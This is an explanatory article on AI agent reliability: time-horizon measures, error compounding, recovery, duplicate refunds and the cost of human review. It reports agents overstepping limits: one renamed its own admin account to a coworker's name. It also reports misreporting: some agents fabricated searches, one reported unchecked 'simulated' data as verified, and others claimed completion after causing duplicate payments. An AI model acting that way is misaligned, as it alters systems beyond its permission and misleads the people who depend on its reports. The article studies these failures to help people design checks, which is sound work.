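The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with length outside that range. Increasing the length of task an agent can complete from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, if a company splits a 20-minute task into 5-minute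 pieces, each piece may be about as hard for the agent as the whole.

### What a 50% horizon implies about 99%

For refunds, the retailer would rather know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time. One way to estimate this is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means the chance of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far, never changes. This is the p^N model again, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

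With a constant hazard rate of λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−λt). The horizon at success rate q is then −ln(q)/λ, and dividing by the 50% horizon removes λ:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32

99% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.0145

The table applies these ratios to Claude Opus 4.6 and compares them with METR's logistic curve.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant hazard rate | Task length on METR's curve |
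|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 51 minutes | A little over an hour |
| 99% | 10 minutes | Roughly 20 seconds |

Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of about 30. A refund that takes a clerk five minutes would be well within the agent's 99% horizon on one curve and far beyond it on the other.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would affect the result much more. If one task in a hundred had a wrong answer key, an agent that made no mistakes would score 99%.

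The 80% horizon is sensitive to such details too. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures can distort the whole curve. When it refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

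### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant hazard rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that it fitted METR's early data well. A constant hazard rate would give each agent a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. One possible reason, suggested in Forethought's web version of the paper, is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a half-life of about 69 steps.

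Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new evidence came from fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success is e^(−(t/s)^κ). The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is less than 1. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

If Ord's revised view were right, an agent would be most likely to fail in the first hour of a long job, so a company could have a clerk watch the beginning and pay less attention later.

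But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can't support this conclusion, because they compare different tasks, some harder than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then completes 63% of ten-step tasks and 47% of twenty-step tasks. It looks as though 37% of runs fail in the first ten steps and only a quarter of the remaining runs fail in the next ten. The hazard rate is constant in every task, but it seems to decline because most runs on hard tasks have failed by the tenth step, leaving mostly runs on easy ones.

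Zhao proves more generally that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Ord had already mentioned the effect of averaging in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Running each task more than once recovers some of the missing information, because the task's difficulty is the same in every run. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a comparable 60-minute task succeeds. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second half hour is riskier than the first, so two 30-minute runs carry the same total risk as one run of a task shorter than 60 minutes. If it falls, they carry the same risk as one run of a task longer than 60 minutes.

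Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For the leading models, succeeding twice on one task was typically as likely as succeeding once on a task about 1.4 times as long. With a constant hazard rate, the second task would be twice as long, so this result suggests a rising rate. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate, but the evidence for a rise depends heavily on which tasks are included. In the basic analysis, nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data showed a clear rise, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people.

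The test also relies on several assumptions, including that the runs are independent once the task is fixed. Another, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that the first 30 minutes of an hour-long task are exactly as hard as a task that ends after 30 minutes. Results recorded only at the end of tasks are usually not enough to check the prefix assumption.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

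To test the prefix assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list, then add the next entry in the other. Each puzzle had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each of 100 puzzles eight times at each length.

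In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but 573 (72%) did when the task continued to step 48. Further comparisons with the same model gave gaps of 14, 13 and 9.5 percentage points. Another open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

Many of Qwen3-8B's extra failures on longer tasks came near the end of the steps those tasks shared with shorter ones. In one experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when more steps followed.

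The most likely cause is that longer puzzles need longer lists. To test this, Zhao gave the model the long lists needed for a 48-step puzzle but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more steps made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of the gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had trouble finding the right entry or whether their reasoning went wrong because it became longer.

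In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing the number of steps a task needs with the amount of text a model can take in. Zhao's lists changed both at once until he separated the two. For example, the refund agent might handle a customer who has sent 40 emails. Her refund still takes ten steps, but the agent has to search far more text for the delivery date.

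Qwen3-8B also did much worse in the second half of the long puzzles. If it had been as accurate on steps 25 to 48 as on the first 24, at least half of the runs in the first experiment would have got all 48 right, but very few did. When Zhao presented the second half as a new task, starting from the correct number, the failure rate fell to about the level of the short puzzles.

Splitting long tasks into parts may help, but only if a person or a program confirms the result of each part before the next begins. Without these checks, errors still compound. If four parts each succeed 93% of the time, all four will succeed only about 75% of the time.

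These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for a refund agent. But the results show that a model can get a step right in a short task and fail at the identical step in a longer one, so the prefix assumption can fail.

### Correlated errors or harder tasks?

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long the work would take a person. Average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer ones. They argue that errors are correlated because an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to stick to it, and that this makes success fall faster than p^N predicts.

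Two models did worse on longer tasks than their results on short tasks predicted. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task is like four short ones in a row, the model should have completed about 33% of the long tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo also did worse than predicted on medium tasks, with each medium task counted as two short ones.

Across all ten models, though, the same calculation underestimates how eight of them did on long tasks. DeepSeek V3, for example, was predicted to complete 74.5% and completed 84.8%. On medium tasks, six models did worse than predicted, one of them only barely. The multiplier of four for long tasks also favors the theory, because every long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one. Using six would lower the predictions, and more models would beat them.

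Even a faster decline would be weak evidence that errors are correlated. Errors that cluster in the same tasks raise the success rate on long tasks, as in the example of the misunderstood customers. If the first error ruins a task, further errors can't lower a pass-or-fail score. Sticking to a wrong idea would lower the score only if the agent could otherwise have recovered.

Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent completed the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, these rose from 1% of runs on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. But these runs had no earlier part that could have gone wrong. It seems more likely that the first part of a long task is harder, or that the agent struggles with longer instructions, much as Qwen3-8B struggled with longer lists. Some runs may also have hit the study's limit of 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks reach sooner.

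How much performance fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person equally long. An agent can load a whole report in one call, while a person has to read every page.

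The HORIZON benchmark lengthens tasks more deliberately, either by adding steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks, or by combining several tasks into one. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In most of these settings, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply as tasks got longer, but agents did badly on the robot tasks after even small extensions.

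If each part had the same chance of failure, success would fall most at the start. At 90% per part, it would go from 90% to 81% to 73%. The sudden drop observed instead suggests that parts added later do more damage than those added earlier. The added parts may be harder, or the agent may lose track of what it is doing. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that set a shop's filter to new products but, after a long stretch of browsing, put a refurbished one in the basket, even though the filter setting was still in its context.

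However, each of their groups of longer tasks contains the shorter tasks plus some new ones, so unlike Zhao's results, theirs don't compare the same steps at two lengths. Both benchmarks fit the explanation that longer tasks contain harder steps or make the same steps harder, but neither provides much evidence of correlated errors.

### What a buyer can learn from a time horizon

A time horizon is most useful for comparing models that METR has tested on the same tasks. In METR's January figures, horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in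 either direction. A buyer can therefore trust a finding that one model's horizon is several times another's more than the number of hours given for either model.

METR's task times don't translate directly to a company's own work. The professionals METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. A clerk who has handled refunds for years might take five minutes on a request that would take a newcomer 20. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions, mostly involve software, and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the whole result rather than only on what a program can check.

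METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A company cannot assume that the time horizon for coding applies to an agent that decides which complaints deserve an exception to its refund policy.

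A large amount of work is also not necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Processing 2,000 refunds at five minutes each would take clerks 167 hours, but each refund is still a five-minute task. Knowing that a model can sometimes complete a 12-hour programming task is therefore little use to the retailer. It needs to know whether the agent gets a short task right more than 99% of the time, and the published horizons are least informative about that.

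To find out more, the retailer could group old requests from its own records by how long they took the clerks, run the agent on each several times, and note whether it was still correct at fixed points, such as after finding the order and deciding whether the item qualified. Zhao recommends recording such checkpoints and also running the same case at two lengths. For example, the retailer could give the agent the email about the leaking kettle, then a longer version in which the customer also complains about a toaster and a late parcel. If the agent gets the kettle complaint wrong more often in the longer version, the retailer should split up such emails before the agent handles them.

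## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

An agent can still complete its task after a mistake if it notices and repairs the mistake in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from older work on dependable computers. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is something wrong in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it should.

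Suppose a customer's kettle arrived on 3 May, but the refund agent reads "3/5" as 5 March. The misreading is the fault, and the wrong date in the agent's context is the error. The failure occurs if the agent tells the customer that she has missed the return deadline. Until then, the agent could recheck the date and correct it without the customer ever knowing. Recovery means finding the error during the run and removing its effects before the task fails.

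### An agent that waited 81 turns

Wang and colleagues describe one run in a simulated software company. An agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator.

The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, without success. Then it opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote a message that began "Hi Alex". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

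Wang and colleagues trace the failure back to the agent's decision to alter the directory. This left a renamed account in the company's systems. The agent's own state was also wrong, because it had messaged Mike but proceeded as if it had asked Alex. This second error explains the waiting better, since the agent could have renamed itself and still written to the right person. The duplicate name and the name at the top of the conversation made both errors visible on screen. A rule that stopped the agent after five identical updates would have saved most of the 22 minutes, but somebody would still have had to correct the account name.

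### Mistakes in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues then examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer questions. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The most common kind was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as reporting a search the agent never performed.

In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one of them acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

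An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop.

That last result partly follows from how the researchers chose their cases. They read only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each that contributed to the failure, which excluded any fault the agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair some mistakes in these runs, then failed because of others. Without successful runs, the study can't show how often agents recover, or how often they ignore contrary evidence and still succeed.

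Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a form, citing the step that supported each entry. The researchers compared its work with existing human labels, which marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the problem within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, more than one step earlier in many of the others, and later in 11, which the researchers checked by hand. An earlier starting point isn't necessarily a disagreement, because a bad plan can precede the step that ruins the task. But no person independently annotated a sample with the same form, so the percentages for kinds of fault are less certain than they appear from the counts.

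A text search, which didn't depend on Claude, showed that 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinating one for 21 of these 25 failures. A company that relied on such labels might replace an agent when the software running the agents needed fixing.

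### When recovery matters more than accuracy

The simplest model of a long task assumes that one wrong step ruins it. Wang and colleagues add a middle state, in which the run contains an error but has not yet failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an error recovers with probability r, fails for good with probability b, or continues with the error. The chances therefore change from one step to the next as follows:

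clean next = (1 − q) × clean now + r × with an error now

with an error next = q × clean now + (1 − r − b) × with an error now

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 3% and b = 5%. The table gives the chance that a run ends clean, for their example and for an agent that makes half as many errors.

| Agent | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3% error rate, no recovery | 74% | 5% |
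| 1.5% error rate, no recovery | 86% | 22% |
| 3% error rate, 25% recovery rate | 88% | 58% |
| 1.5% error rate, 25% recovery rate | 94% | 75% |

Over 100 steps, recovery helps far more than halving the error rate. An agent that never recovered would need an error rate of about 0.5% to do as well as the third agent. On a ten-step refund, the two improvements help about equally, because the agent has fewer steps in which to make errors or find them.

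These rates are invented, and in the model every error can be repaired until the run fails. The refund agent can correct a date it misread at step six, but if it pays the wrong customer at step eight, noticing the mistake at step nine doesn't recover the money.

### How often do agents recover?

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well agents recover from their mistakes, using 619 failed runs by six models that operate a computer through its screen. The tasks often involved several applications. Ten graduate researchers marked the decisive mistake in each run. The team then replayed the run up to that mistake, or up to 25 steps beyond it, and let the same model continue. The model did this three times from each starting point: without help, after a warning that an error existed, and after being told where the error was and what kind it was.

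| Model | Recovered without help | Warned of an error | Told where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12% | 18% | 31% |

Without help, these three models noticed that something was wrong in only 31% to 38% of cases. Telling them there was a mistake helped a little, and telling them where it was helped much more, so finding the mistake is a large part of the problem. But even when the models were given its location, they failed to repair it in more than half of cases.

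These starting points are harder than average because they come from runs that the same model had already failed. GPT-5.5, for example, completed 85% of the tasks when it began from scratch. The figures therefore underestimate recovery in general. In the model above, a run with an error eventually recovers with probability r/(r + b), which is 83% for the agents with a 25% recovery rate. If that probability were actually 23%, r would be about 1.5%, and 11% of 100-step runs would end without an uncorrected error, instead of 58%.

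Part of the difficulty came from the scaffold, which kept only the 20 most recent screenshots. When the models resumed 25 steps after the mistake, the screenshot that showed it was gone, and none recovered from any of the 180 starting points. The missing screenshot may not be the whole explanation, because the errors had also had more time to spread. An agent that handles a refund in ten steps would still have its early steps in context.

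Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful repairs, and its recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work left the rate at 0.35%. This suggests models recover poorly in part because their training consists mostly of tasks that went well.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can return a computer to an earlier state. They took successful runs, pushed them off course, and let the agent continue. To see whether the agent had restored the earlier state, they replayed the rest of the original actions and checked whether the task still succeeded. Agents rarely tried to restore anything unprompted. Explicit instructions to do so raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents had some ability to recover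 that they weren't using.

Telling agents to go back whenever something looks wrong may not help them complete more tasks, however. On complete tasks, adding a recovery procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% but lowered that of EvoCUA-32B, an open model, from 54.9% to 51.6%. Bang and colleagues conclude that poor recovery can derail a run. This is plausible, since an agent that wrongly believes it has restored a document will edit the wrong version. But they ran each setting only twice, and the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller.

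### Why restoring the agent doesn't undo a refund

Software engineers often deal with errors by rollback, which means returning a system to a saved earlier state. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to information that several agents shared.

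The 56 may include some runs that a restart would have saved, because a model can choose a different plan on its second attempt. Bang and colleagues found that when EvoCUA-32B had only a few attempts, it solved more of its failed tasks if they returned it to the step before its error than if they restarted it. But the 35 is probably too optimistic for a refund agent, because in 92 of the 95 runs the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system and so had no such changes to undo.

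Suppose the retailer's scaffold saves the agent's state after step seven. The agent then issues a $40 refund and the payment service pays it, but the scaffold crashes before recording the result. When the scaffold restores the saved state, the agent has no record of the payment and issues the refund again. Wang and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues demonstrated a double payment after a rollback in *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of five agent frameworks.

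The retailer now has to recover $40 from a customer who did nothing wrong. Engineers use the term "compensation" for an action that offsets an earlier one. Compensation can fail too, because the customer may have cancelled the card or may object to a charge she didn't authorise.

An agent can also issue a second refund when there has been no rollback. If it requests a refund and gets no reply, the request may never have arrived, the service may have paid but its reply was lost, or the service may still be working on it. The agent can't tell which from the missing reply alone. If it tries again, it may pay the customer twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

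### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The obvious remedy is to check the system of record, the database the retailer treats as authoritative, before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this in simulated billing, email and other services, where replies could be dropped and each action's actual effects counted. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of cases.

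Checking before resending didn't help when the original request was still in progress. The models found no record of it, sent it again, and caused a duplicate in 56% of cases. Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the first request was lost, the agent must eventually resend it to complete the task. But when it resends, it can't tell a lost request from one that is still delayed.

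Waiting before checking is a partial solution. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%.

An idempotence key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request, works better because the service carries out only one request per label. When Li gave every service this feature, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults he introduced. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key out of its first request or changed it for the second. The retailer can prevent both by having its software, rather than the agent, create the key from the order number and the item. It would then need a separate rule for customers who are owed two refunds on one item.

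These percentages apply only when something has already gone wrong with a request. If that happens to one refund in 1,000 and half of those cases lead to duplicates, the retailer would issue one duplicate refund a day. The agent's reports probably wouldn't reveal it, because Li's agents described the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate. Somebody would have to compare the payments with the orders to find it.

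Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout without telling the model. When Li added this feature, the share of cases in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem. Two small models completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions, but when the reply to a successful request disappeared, they correctly finished only 47% of the tasks they could otherwise do. With simple automatic retries, 53% of all trials produced a duplicate. The scaffold caused much of this, and a more careful model could not have prevented that part.

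Keys have limits too. Sah and colleagues interrupted some operations halfway through, as if the refund agent had paid the customer but only partly updated the order record. Neither retries nor keys rescued any of these runs. Having the agent check the state first rescued 26%, all in one of the four workflows. It rescued none in the other three because the agent couldn't see the unfinished work or couldn't clean it up.

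Some evidence supports having agents escalate to a person. In Li's experiment, when a service gave the agent no way to look up what had happened, the leading models asked a human operator in 87% of cases, and only 13% of cases ended in a duplicate. When they could look it up, they relied on the lookup and caused duplicates in about 30% of cases. But the operator was simulated, and it always knew what had happened and answered within 15 minutes, which the retailer can't expect of its clerks.

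A safety feature can also discourage an agent from asking for help. Li added software described as checking before any request was repeated. GPT-6 Sol then escalated 3% of delayed requests, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the software couldn't detect requests in progress either.

The evidence for independent judges, second models that review the agent's work, is weaker. Wang and colleagues' annotator thought that a judge that read the evidence the agent hadn't used could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, more than any other remedy, and that rechecking facts against the outside world could have caught it in 43%. But nobody reran the tasks with these remedies, and a judge may ignore the evidence as the agents did. If the order database is a week out of date, a judge that reads the same database will also approve the second kettle refund. The judge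 needs a different source, such as the payment service's own records.

A fixed task contract, which sets out the goal, the limits and the required evidence before the agent starts, could have reached 67% by the same estimate. The contract would have allowed the agent in the simulated company to read the staff directory but not change it. For a refund, a contract could require a delivery date from the order system and cap the payment at the price the customer paid. The scaffold would have to enforce these terms, as with any other limit on the agent. A contract can't correct a mistake in its own terms, such as an outdated refund policy.

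### Can early warning signs predict a failure?

If an agent showed reliable signs of trouble, the retailer could pause it before the payment and call a clerk. One mistake is often followed by another. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which GPT-4's attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some files may simply be hard to edit, in which case the first failure was a sign of that difficulty rather than the cause of the next failure.

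The same ambiguity affects systems that predict failure from the early part of a run. According to Wang and colleagues, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem. The usual score for these systems measures how well they distinguish failed runs from successful ones, but almost all the pairs compared came from different tasks. When both runs were of the same task, early predictions were close to chance. The retailer could use such a system to identify a gift-card order with two payers as risky, but not yet to identify which attempt at that order is going wrong. It could send difficult orders to a clerk before the agent starts, and would hardly need to watch the run.

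False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10% of refund runs fail and, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, 31% of the failed runs contain a warning. Suppose also that 5% of successful runs contain one, which is a guess because Wang and colleagues didn't read successful runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 31 would then have a justified warning, 45 would have a false one, and 69 would fail without a warning.

Simple rules may be more useful than predictions for the most obvious cases. The agent that waited for Alex sent the same update 81 times, and a program can count repeated messages without estimating probabilities. Wang and colleagues' annotator thought that rules against stalling could have applied to 40% of the failed runs. But Magentic-One could already detect loops, and its agents usually responded with a new plan based on the same false belief. When a system detects a loop, it has to stop the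 run or bring in somebody who will check the facts again.

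## When does checking an agent's work cost more than the agent saves?

Agents often overlook their own mistakes, so companies pay people to look for them. If the checking takes too long or misses too much, a company is better off leaving the work with its staff. Whether an agent saves money depends on its success rate, the quality of the check, and the cost of the errors the check misses.

### A cost model for the refund agent

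All the figures in this model are invented. Costs are in minutes of clerk time, so a supplier's bill or a lost payment is converted to the time a clerk would work for the same money.

| Event | Cost in clerk minutes |
|---|---|
| A clerk handles a refund by hand | 12 |
| The agent handles it | 1 |
| A clerk checks the agent's proposal | 4 |
| A clerk catches an error and redoes the refund | 15 |
| A wrong refund takes effect | 400 |

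A check catches 80% of the agent's errors. Clerks working by hand make an error in 1% of cases, and each error loses 400 minutes. A refund by hand therefore takes an average of 16 minutes, 12 to process it and 4 for errors.

With a checked agent, the retailer pays 5 minutes for every refund. If the agent's error rate is e, clerks catch and redo 0.8e of the refunds and miss 0.2e:

checked agent = 5 + (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 400)e = 5 + 92e

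unchecked agent = 1 + 400e

A checked agent costs less than a clerk working alone when 5 + 92e is less than 16, which requires an error rate (e) below 12.0%, or a success rate above 88.0%. Dropping the check saves money when 1 + 400e is less than 5 + 92e, which requires a success rate above 98.7%. Between success rates of 88.0% and 98.7%, the cheapest arrangement is an agent with a clerk checking everything.

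An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90.4% of ten-step refunds. Each refund takes 39 minutes without checking and 13.8 minutes with it, so the retailer saves time, 2.2 minutes out of 16, only if it checks the agent's work.

A manager who timed the work would see a much larger saving, because running the agent, checking its work and redoing failures take only about 6 minutes, against 12 by hand. The rest of the time is spent later, when customers complain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls the manager's measure the stopwatch view of time saved, and the measure that includes complaints the ledger view. Customers would also be worse off, with about 38 a day getting a wrong refund, compared with 20 when clerks did everything. The agent would need a 95% success rate to bring that back down to 20.

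The thresholds move a good deal if the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Checked agent beats the clerk above | Dropping the check pays above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 88.0% | 98.7% |
| A check takes 8 minutes | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| A check takes 1 minute | 84.8% | 99.7% |
| A missed error costs 100 minutes | 75.0% | 94.1% |
| A check catches 40% of errors | 95.5% | 97.4% |

As checks get slower, the range of success rates at which checking everything is the cheapest option shrinks from both ends. Once a check takes more than about 11.5 minutes, nearly as long as the refund itself, checking everything is never the cheapest option.

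The last row could explain why some pilots go well and then fail to scale. Suppose the agent succeeds 92% of the time. In the pilot, two attentive clerks catch 80% of its errors, and a refund takes 12.4 minutes, which is less than 16. At full volume, tired clerks catch only 40%, and a refund takes 24.7 minutes, so the retailer loses money on refunds even though the agent is as reliable as before.

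### What people save once they count checking and rework

Few studies measure checking time on its own, but some compare whole jobs done with and without AI. From February to June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026).

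That result is now out of date. A second trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now calls the trial's method unreliable, partly because many developers run several agents at once.

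The first trial also recorded some of the rework. In Lijo's re-analysis, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after a review if they had been allowed to use AI, compared with 9.7 minutes if they hadn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct estimate of how long checking takes, based on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, and graders preferred its work to a human expert's 39% of the time.

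An expert can try GPT-5 once, review the result and do the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that this is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, or 1.39 times if the expert keeps trying until a result is acceptable. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, a single try made the expert slower. Their formula implies a break-even win rate of about 28%, at which the expected time saved on a 404-minute task equals the time spent reviewing.

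The estimate has errors in both directions. Graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker, so a real expert would redo less of it than the estimate assumes. But the estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad result, and it leaves out the cost of disasters, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing work.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but review time also limits how much time better models can save. Lijo points out that even a perfect, instant model could make these experts only 3.7 times as fast if they still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Similarly, a clerk who checks every refund would still spend 5 minutes on each one, even if the refund agent were perfect.

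People who check an AI's work too little can finish faster but make more mistakes. In one experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that GPT-4 did badly and gave it to consultants. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. Of those who had GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, only 60% were right, in an average of 26.2 minutes. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, and he doubts many clients would accept those terms.

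### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies have the most experience of checking large amounts of AI work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that had set out to double its output with AI.

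By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The company's total had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

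Reviews of developers' work also took about 12% longer on average after they adopted AI, although this seems to be elapsed time, which includes waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. These increases add much less to the reviewers' workload than having three times as many changes to review.

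Lighter human review did no obvious harm at this company, where developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or much of the earlier review may have caught little. Reversals may also be too crude a measure, since a team may leave a slightly wrong change in place for months.

Reviewers elsewhere are less comfortable. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to. Nearly half (47%) said this had happened more often since AI began writing code, while 19% said less often. Most (56%) found reviewing more draining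 than before.

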